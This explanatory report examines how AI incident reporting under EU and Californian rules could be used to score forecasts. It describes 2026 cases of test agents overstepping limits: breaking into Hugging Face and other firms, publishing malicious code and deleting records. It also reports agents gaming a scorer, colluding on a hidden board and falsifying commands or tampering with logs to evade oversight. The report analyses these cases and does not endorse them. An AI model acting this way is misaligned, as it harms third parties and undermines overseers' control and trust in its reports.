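|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Under the Act: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophe; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring |
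| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Publication | None required | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
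| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| In force | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 |

The maximum penalties for failing to report differ greatly between Europe and California. In Europe, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. California's penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A smaller company therefore has to report incidents but pays nothing if it doesn't.

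New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's.

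### How bad an event has to be

Most of California's four kinds of incident make poor precursors. "Harm from a catastrophe" means that a single incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion of damage. A forecast of that event is a forecast of the catastrophe itself, so it has the same scoring problem that precursors are meant to avoid. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt. Deception is the only kind that can count without any harm, but it must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase SB 53 does not define.

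California said that the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A developer that had forecast no reportable incidents in California that month would have been right.

Some want a lower threshold for reporting incidents. OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to those that must be reported, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations,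 released in November, would widen the range of reportable incidents and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December.

A lower reporting threshold would produce more events to score, and more of them would be true precursors. It would also make new counts incomparable with earlier ones, so officials would have to classify each report under both the old and new definitions until the older forecasts' deadlines had passed.

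The European definition has a different weakness. The Code sets a five-day deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach", but the Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity. If a model broke into another company's systems and copied files without damaging anything, the developer could argue that no serious incident had occurred. The same break-in could resolve a question as yes under the Code and no under SB 53, so forecasters need to know which text the resolver will use.

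Neither system collects reports of near misses alone. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories for near-miss data only as background to a report on a serious incident, so a developer that had many near misses but no serious incident would file nothing.

### Who could use the reports to resolve a forecast

The public could resolve very few forecasts from these reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that Californian reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. According to the text of the law on the legal database Counsel Stack, the annual summary goes to the Legislature and the Governor and combines all developers' incidents without naming anyone. If the total were three, outsiders could score a forecast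 for the whole industry but not for a single company. A total of zero would be more useful, because it would show that no company had reported an incident.

Cal OES and the AI Office could privately score named companies. The AI Office receives the signatories' frameworks as well as their incident reports. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally every three months, so the state could ask for forecasts through this existing confidential channel.

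As with threshold crossings, officials would first have to decide whether to date an incident by when it happened, when the developer discovered it or when the developer reported it. The date it happened is the best choice if the forecast concerns danger, but then the count for a year isn't final until developers have discovered all of that year's incidents. Under the Code, the reporting period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. The final report, with an analysis of the cause, is due 60 days after the incident is "resolved", which depends on when the developer takes corrective measures.

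The number of reports can also be lower than the number of incidents, because the Code lets a developer cover several similar incidents in one report if they occur close together. A question about "the number of reports" could therefore resolve at one after six incidents.

As of mid-November 2026, neither authority appears to have published how many reports it has received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the reporting portal but gives no count. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) says the annual summaries begin in 2027, so the first official figure may come within months. It could well be zero, given how severe an event must be to require a report.

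SB 53 also bars a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This arguably covers published probabilities. If a developer's own analysts put a risk at 1% and the company published 0.01%, it might be breaking the law even if no incident ever tested the number. The provision could discourage developers from misstating the last factor in a risk model, which can't be scored. It could also lead a company's lawyers to advise against publishing any number.

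### The Paris declaration on early warning

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to BetaKit, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

According to the news site Arab48 (2026), the signatories promised to develop early-warning systems and share information about serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control. They also agreed to set common standards for reporting incidents. These would help a scorer most, because the same event could then resolve a forecast the same way in every country that adopted them.

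What would count as an early warning is less clear. President Emmanuel Macron's post on the meeting, quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), refers to sharing alerts "in the event of a serious incident", which means after something has gone wrong. A warning before the harm would be closer to a near-miss report, a kind of event that the EU and Californian rules leave out. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), so for now nobody could score a forecast of the number of warnings.

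Hugging Face signed too, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah (2026). If the companies that AI systems attack can raise alerts themselves, officials will not have to rely entirely on the developers.

### Forecasting a count

A developer that expects several incidents a year needs to forecast how many there will be. The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently of each other and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

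P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1. For a developer that forecasts an average of two incidents a year, the formula gives a 14% chance of none, 27% of one, 27% of two, 18% of three, 9% of four and 5% of five or more. One number therefore implies a probability for every possible count, and a scorer can apply the logarithmic score to the count that occurs:

score = k ln λ − λ − ln k!

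This score is proper. If the developer believes the average is μ and reports λ, its expected score is μ ln λ − λ, minus a term that does not depend on λ. The slope is μ/λ − 1, which is zero only when λ = μ.

One year of incident counts is weak evidence of whose forecast is right. A developer with a true average of four incidents a year would still have two or fewer in 24% of years. A count of two is only 1.8 times as likely with a true average of two as with an average of four. If the true average is four, it typically takes about three years of counts to favour four over two by ten to one.

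Real incidents probably break both assumptions behind the formula. The rate is unlikely to stay steady as models improve, and *Trust but Verify* predicts that incidents will become more frequent. Incidents also cluster, since one faulty test environment can let many agents out. If half of all years average one incident and the other half average seven, the overall average is four, but the chance of a year with no incidents is 18%, compared with 2% under a simple Poisson forecast with an average of four. The chance of ten or more is about 8.5%, compared with 0.8%. A developer that used the simple formula would look careless in both the best and worst years even though its average was right, so it should be free to submit a wider distribution.

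### Filed reports and real incidents

A bigger problem is that the count includes only the incidents that developers file. If a developer has λ incidents a year on average and files a share r of them, the authority receives

λ × r

reports a year on average. When each incident has the same independent chance of reaching the authority, the number of reports also follows a Poisson distribution, with this smaller average.

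A developer that has four incidents a year and reports half of them is perfectly calibrated against its reports if it forecasts two. An honest developer that has two incidents a year, reports both and forecasts two will have an identical record, though its models cause half as many incidents. More years of data cannot distinguish the two developers, because the expected number of reports depends only on the product of the incident rate λ and the reporting rate r.

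A developer can even improve its score by under-reporting. If it expects four incidents a year, forecasts four and files them all, its expected logarithmic score is about −2.09 a year. If it files only half and forecasts two, its expected score rises to about −1.70, because smaller counts vary less and are easier to predict. If it files nothing and forecasts zero, its score is perfect. But if it files half and still forecasts the four it expects to happen, its expected score falls to about −2.32, so a developer that under-reports scores worse by forecasting the real rate honestly.

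A developer that has four incidents a year, but whose monitoring misses half of them, will sincerely believe that it has two. Under the Code, a signatory has to look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research papers as well as in its own data, but it decides how hard to look.

Officials could estimate r by comparing independent reports from developers and outsiders, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and recatching animals. Members of the public can report through California's portal, and the Code requires signatories to tell users and other companies about any direct channel to the authorities. Suppose developers file 20 incidents and outsiders report ten, four of which developers also filed. Developers then seem to file about 40% of incidents, which implies a total of about 50.

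This estimate is rough because four out of ten is a small sample. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, which would put the total anywhere from under 30 to over 160. The method also assumes that outsiders are as likely to notice the incidents a developer hides as the ones it files. In practice, a dramatic incident is more likely both to reach the press and to be reported to the authority, so the method would overestimate r and underestimate the total. Spot checks would help, since signatories have to keep their documentation of incidents for at least five years and an inspector could read a random sample of the underlying logs.

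### What pilots, air traffic controllers and hospitals report

Experience in aviation suggests that r can be very low and depends heavily on what happens to people who report. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory for people who work in aviation, made the reports confidential, and exempted those who filed them from punishment. Air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Some of the new reports were probably about minor events, but most of the rise must have come from controllers reporting what they had previously kept to themselves, since Danish airspace had not become 60 times as dangerous. A forecast based on the old figures would have scored very badly.

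The United States adopted a similar arrangement in the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect confidential reports itself, but pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns database users that report counts show only the minimum number of such events.

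Hospital staff can fail to report incidents even when they have nothing to hide. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated in 2012 that hospitals' internal reporting systems captured about 14% of the events that harmed patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Staff did not report most of the rest because they did not think those events were reportable. If AI developers did no better, a company with four incidents a year would file about one report every two years.

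These systems rely on individuals to report, whereas an AI developer's report comes from a company with lawyers and a compliance department. A company may be more thorough than a tired nurse, but it also has more to lose, and it can weigh the consequences of reporting against the risk of being caught not reporting.

### Learning from reports and scoring with them

Penalties for hiding incidents lead a developer to report more of them, unless it also expects to be penalized for what its reports contain. If a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught hiding an incident, a $1 million penalty makes hiding cost $200,000 on average. It then has a financial reason to report only if the resulting bad publicity, lawsuits and lower standing with regulators would cost less than that. The €600 million maximum penalty for a company with €20 billion in turnover would make hiding far more expensive,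 if the Commission ever imposed it.

Developers have reason to worry about the consequences of reporting an incident. Signatories to the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not protect them from being sued over it. SB 53 allows the state Attorney General to pass incident reports to other parts of government, so the official who brings cases against developers can also see their reports. CalMatters reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the week of the November recommendations. Nothing suggests that he relied on an incident report, but the lawsuit may still make other developers wary of reporting.

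Scoring could also discourage reporting. An authority that wants to learn from incidents needs many candid reports, including reports of minor incidents and near misses, and should welcome a year in which they triple. But if it also uses the number of reports to judge a developer's forecasts, and uses those forecasts to decide how closely to supervise the developer, each extra report can count against the developer that filed it. The developer can protect its score by reading the definition of a reportable incident narrowly. Since officials see only what it files, they would then learn less about both its incidents and its forecasting.

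One option, modeled on the American aviation system, is to keep the two uses apart. One body could collect confidential reports of near misses and minor incidents, give immunity to developers that report promptly, and publish the lessons without sharing the counts with the scorer. The scored forecasts would then cover only incidents that outsiders are likely to notice, such as a death or a break-in at another company, where hiding is hard and r is close to 1. A developer would gain nothing by staying silent about its near misses. But the scorer would have few events, and none of the incidents that developers catch before anyone outside is harmed.

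## The 2026 breaches by AI agents under test: how to count a near miss

In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies several times while developers were testing how well the agents could hack. Break-ins like these should be among the easiest incidents to score, because the victim is likely to notice, but some of the victims noticed nothing. Each developer's total also depends heavily on what a scorer counts as one event.

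### What happened

In July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in hacking exercises, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have open internet access, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they gained it on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories and took some internal data. MyJoyOnline reports that they also used four accounts on four other online services.

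Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that someone had hacked it with autonomous AI, and it reported the attack to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about separate activity in OpenAI's own network led its staff to investigate, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. It says the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products.

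Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. All three happened in exercises run with Irregular, which also tests OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of publication had not noticed the break-ins.

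On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The first search had missed it, and a second search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, which was not in the July account.

Other cases were also discovered late. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed on 4 August that agents using Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked real people and organisations during a test in which it had deliberately given them internet access. The agents submitted malicious code to a public software project and tried to persuade its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) also reports that on the same day OpenAI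 said its models had reached the internet in Irregular's tests. Meta and Google had cases in Irregular's tests too. An agent's unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare portal in June became public only in September.

### One event, 700 or none

A developer might forecast how many times its agents will break into an outside organisation this year. Depending on how breaches are counted, the Hugging Face attack could add nothing, one or about 700 to the total.

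The figure of 700 comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of whom work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Their decisions were far from independent, since the agents shared tools and assigned each other work. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90% quickly joined in. That percentage is worth recording as a measure of how readily these models join an attack already in progress, but counting each agent separately would treat one week's events as 700 pieces of evidence.

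Nobody has reported lasting harm to Hugging Face, which is the argument for counting nothing. But a rule based on lasting harm would exclude near misses, the events a precursor scheme most needs. It would also have to settle whether a stolen file counts as lasting harm, since nobody can undo the copying. People already use "near miss" loosely. In August, METR applied the term to two attacks by outsiders on its own systems, although in one of them the thieves spent a substantial amount of METR's credit with an AI provider.

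The count seems to be one if an event means all connected activity from the first unauthorised access until someone contains it. By that rule, the four test runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company are also one event, and Anthropic counts them that way. Public databases may group more activity together. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers the break-ins at all three organisations, although three different models were responsible.

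The number of near misses is even harder to establish. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them. thezvi described these as occasions of open access to the internet, but Anthropic's July report doesn't give the number of runs in which Claude obtained it.

### Tests and products

All these incidents happened in tests, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its first three incidents, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack. A regulator assessing how dangerous a released product is could fairly leave these incidents out.

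The victims were real, however, and a catastrophe could start inside a laboratory as well as with a customer. The NRC's standard credits only safeguards already in place, so filters that a developer had switched off would not count. A scheme could ask for separate forecasts of incidents in testing and in customers' use, because incidents in testing depend mostly on the models and the laboratory's security, while those in customers' use also depend on the filters.

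The table applies seven rules to the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's four incidents, AISI's test and Irregular's test of OpenAI's models.

| Counting rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Every incident, including failed attacks and tests run by others | 3 | 5 |
| Confirmed break-ins only | 1 | 4 |
| One for each outside organisation or account holder affected | At least 5 | At least 5 |
| One for each agent or test run that took part in a break-in | About 700 | 7 |
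| Only break-ins reported to have destroyed an outsider's data | 0 | 1 |
| Only break-ins during customers' use | 0 | 0 |
| One for each cause of a confirmed break-in | 1 | 1 |

Anthropic has the worse record under three of the rules, OpenAI under one, and the two tie under the rest. The AISI incident appears in both columns of the first row because agents based on both companies' models took part, so adding the developers' totals would count it twice. Meta and Google would each have at least one incident under the first rule.

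A simple count also gives a narrow escape the same weight as a minor lapse. The NRC grades its precursors, and AI developers can grade theirs by rerunning an agent many times from a saved point in the incident. Anthropic's research model looked good because it stopped its attack, but it carried on in most reruns. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes findings that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October about the attack on the software project. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of reruns from one point, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. Reruns can show how often a model takes a harmful step, but not how much damage the step would do.

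### One contractor, several companies

All four incidents at Anthropic happened in exercises that the same contractor built, and in all four a configuration error left internet access open. If they count as one event with one cause, they match a forecast of one break-in a year. If they were independent, they make that forecast look poor, because a Poisson distribution with a mean of one gives only a 2% chance of four or more.

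The error explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not what they did there. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models seemed to believe that everything they found was simulated. It withdrew that claim in September, and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to do harm to finish a task. When it edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

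AISI's case supports the later account. Its test had no configuration error, and Mythos 5 still attacked a real project. A scorer who classified every incident as a "contractor's mistake" would miss the evidence that one model behaved much worse than others.

Forecasting two questions would separate the causes. The first is whether any test environment will give agents access they should not have. Incidents that share a contractor's error count once towards this question, however many developers were affected. The second is whether a model that has such access will attack, and here each model's behaviour counts as separate evidence. Separating the questions also clarifies who should forecast each one, because a developer knows its own models but may know little about a contractor's network.

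The discoveries also had common causes. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and its July post urged other laboratories to search too. Counting incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a burst in late summer, although Anthropic's had occurred from January onwards. METR reported in August that an initial scan of its tests had found no agents hacking outsiders, but Anthropic's initial scan had missed one such case.

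### Whether anyone had forecast it

No published forecast appears to have given a probability to an event like the Hugging Face attack before it happened. Anthropic says its pre-release testing did not anticipate its own incidents either. The tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved within its bounds.

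OpenAI had enough information to make a useful forecast. By 26 May, agents in training had got onto the internet, and some had used strangers' Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking exercise, but the staff on call let the exercise continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut it down, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

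Someone who knew all this on 7 July should have thought a break-in that month quite possible. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. If they had signed the company's forecast, it would have left out the best evidence. Scorers might therefore ask how information about small incidents reaches the people who make forecasts.

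### How far a near miss should move the estimate

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and then learns of a near miss, Z. What matters is how much more likely Z was in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not:

factor = P(Z|C) / P(Z|not C)

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of catastrophe by this factor. If the factor is three, odds of 1 to 99 (a probability of 1%) become 3 to 99, a probability of 3/102, or about 2.9%. A factor of ten would raise the probability to 9.2%, and a factor of one would leave it at 1%.

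A factor of three could mean that Z had a 90% chance in the dangerous world and a 30% chance in the safe one. A forecaster who believes this should also have been ready to lower the estimate from 1% to about 0.14% if the year had passed without such an event.

A forecast made beforehand would have limited how far a developer could raise its estimate of the chance of catastrophe after the break-in. P(C|Z) is at most P(C)/P(Z), because P(Z|C) can't exceed 1. A developer that had put the chance of a break-in at 60% and the chance of catastrophe at 1% could not consistently raise that second estimate above 1.7%. If it had put the chance of a break-in at 5%, it could have gone as high as 20%. Nobody published a figure, so if developers now claim that they half expected the attack, or critics claim that it was a shock, nobody can check.

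The counting rules matter even more for updating a forecast than for scoring it. If a forecaster started at 1% and tripled the odds for each of Anthropic's four incidents, treating them as independent, the odds would rise 81-fold and the probability would reach 45%. If the four shared one cause, the forecaster would triple the odds once, and the probability would reach 2.9%.

The factor also depends on the type of catastrophe. Suppose half of the 1% comes from people using AI to make a biological weapon, and break-ins by agents are no more likely in a world heading for that catastrophe than in one that isn't. If the factor for the other half is three, the total rises only to about 2%.

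### Why informed people disagree about the factor

Two people could agree that the Hugging Face attack had a 90% chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe but disagree about its chance in a safe world. If one puts that chance at 75%, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and a 1% forecast of catastrophe rises to 1.2%. If the other puts it at 9%, the ratio is ten. Their disagreement is about what kind of behaviour the attack was.

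Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify answers obtained that way.

On one reading, unusually capable agents were cheating on a test. OpenAI calls such cheating a common problem in training. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A Hugging Face engineer who worked on the company's own report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Developers who will never cause a catastrophe may also train persistent agents, accidentally set them impossible tasks and leave gaps in their security. If so, an attack like this was likely in the safe world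 too.

The other reading gives more weight to what the agents did to reach that narrow goal. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands, though all the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale. The agents wanted to fool an automatic scorer, but people looking for misbehaviour read the same transcripts. One would expect to see coordination, rule-breaking and concealment on the way to losing control of AI systems, and on this reading they should be much rarer in a world where developers keep control.

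Both readings rely on what agents wrote while they worked, which is uncertain evidence of their motives. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. The investigators at OpenAI also looked almost entirely at the week of 7 to 13 July, so their inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

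According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answer would bear directly on the factor. Reruns would support the first reading if agents willing to hack a company for a test score refused once people's lives were at stake, and the second if they carried on. Under an agreement with Anthropic, METR is to investigate the company's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, but it does not appear to have published findings as of mid-November 2026.

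## Falling counts without falling danger: Texas City and reports of AI misuse

The number of recorded incidents can fall while the danger grows. This happened at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators restarting a distillation tower pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's level gauge could measure only the bottom nine feet. Shortly before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the gauge showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid into a drum with an open stack, which overflowed. The liquid evaporated into a cloud and caught fire. Everyone who died was a contractor working in or near trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

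### What BP counted

BP judged the refinery's safety mainly by its recordable injury rate, the annual number of reportable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that the rate was their "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery wrote to supervisors that safety performance in early 2005 "may be the best ever".

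The injury rate also affected pay. Cost targets made up 50% of the refinery's bonus plan and safety made up 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure in the plan, so the plan did not measure process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, yet BP's head of refining raised its bonus scores.

The measures that bore on explosions were getting worse:

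| Measure at Texas City | Change | Did it affect bonuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" by July 2004 | Yes |
| Share of process safety tasks completed | 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 | Only until 2003 |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 in 2002, 607 in 2004 | No |

The refinery's process safety manager said that the completion rate had fallen since BP took it out of the bonus formula. BP was also cutting budgets in those years, so the bonus change may not have been the only reason.

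BP never counted many of the warnings as safety incidents. Of eight earlier releases from the same drum and stack, three appeared in no BP database and staff filed five as environmental releases. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range, and nobody reported it. The refinery's 2005 business plan listed as a risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences".

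The same plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". This forecast needed no special insight, because 23 people had died there in the previous 30 years. If those deaths had come one at a time, the chance of at least one in any 18 months would have been about 68%. Some deaths came in groups, so the true figure was lower. The refinery's history of deaths was a better guide to the danger than the injury rate its managers praised.

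BP's executives in London had less information. The Board found that reports to them and to BP's directors left out the refinery's three major accidents in 2004. The federal safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

### Whether minor accidents predict major ones

The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. BP's personal safety programme worked reasonably well, and the rate of recordable incidents across its refining and marketing business fell by 12% between 2002 and 2003. But most injuries come from falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with explosions.

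A hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 injuries a year, 19 from falls, cuts and vehicles and one from a chemical release. Managers then halve the injuries from falls, cuts and vehicles, but reduced maintenance doubles those from chemical releases. The total falls to 11.5 and the injury rate falls from 1.0 to about 0.6 per 100 workers, although the danger of an explosion has probably risen.

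Trevor Kletz, a process safety expert quoted by the Chemical Safety Board, observed that many companies with serious accidents had very low rates of injuries that kept people off work, and that the low rates had made them complacent. His judgement comes from case histories of companies that had accidents, so it does not show how many companies with equally low rates never had a serious accident. A proper test would compare injury rates and major accidents across many plants, including those that had none.

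Some minor events probably predict major ones. The Board cites industry guidelines that say near misses and similar events come before almost all serious accidents. At Texas City these were the overfilled towers and the eight releases from the stack, which had the same mechanism as the explosion. Such events look more predictive in hindsight than they were, because nobody counts the overfilled towers at refineries that never exploded. Still, the releases are much better candidate precursors than injuries such as sprained ankles.

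After the explosion, the Baker Panel recommended that BP develop leading and lagging indicators of process safety and that its directors monitor the results. Leading indicators, such as the share of equipment inspections finished on time, track the work that prevents accidents, while lagging indicators, such as a count of near misses, track controls that have already failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also asked BP's executives for a better incident reporting system. The Toledo refinery in Ohio, one of the five the panel reviewed, later had a fatal fire, which the board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects with Texas City. One fire doesn't prove that the new indicators failed, but BP's refineries clearly still had serious accidents.

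### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A common version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

**Luck.** A measure usually combines the thing people care about with some noise:

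M = G + noise

where M is the measure and G is the goal. Anyone who picks the best value of M also picks favourable noise. Suppose a regulator rewards the developer with the fewest incidents, and half the variation between developers is luck. If the winner's count is ten below average, its true rate is probably only about five below. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, and it affects every imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with AI agents, describes it as apparently the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for the noise.

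**Extreme values.** A relationship that holds in the ordinary range may fail outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. The level gauge at Texas City had a similar flaw. A fall in recorded misuse from 60 cases to 40 might well reflect better safeguards, but a fall to zero would more likely mean that nobody was looking for misuse.

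Good management probably makes both injuries and explosions less likely, so refineries with fewer injuries may also have fewer explosions. If managers act only on injuries, for instance by enforcing handrail use, they weaken that connection. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes students' grades, which teaches the students nothing.

People whose pay or reputation depends on a measure will look for easy ways to change it. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras, killed them and collected the money.

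*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the last category is too broad to be very useful and that simple noise doesn't seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. Keeping noise separate is still useful for scoring because it is the only one of the four that more data would fix.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the harmful form is more likely when the measure and the goal are more often very far apart. Incident counts could easily have such gaps, because one catastrophe can do more damage than all recorded incidents together. A safety team that works on whatever lowers the count may have less time for the work that would prevent the catastrophe.

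### What reports of AI misuse count

Misuse attempts are the most common precursors a developer could forecast, and the count depends heavily on how hard the developer looks for them. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, and Anthropic has published similar ones. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers, hackers and covert influence operations, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

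That count covers networks found, stopped and made public, and each network can involve many requests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts, produce code for automating logins, and polish their own internal work reports. A scorer could treat all of that as one attempt, or count every account or every request. OpenAI says it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. That is sensible for catching criminals, but it means investigators must judge what counts as one attempt.

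Developers also publish only a selection of cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) lists eight case studies: three on scams, one on "virtual targeting" and four on covert influence operations. An outsider can't tell from the list whether attempts of other kinds were rare, whether the investigators missed them, or whether OpenAI left them out.

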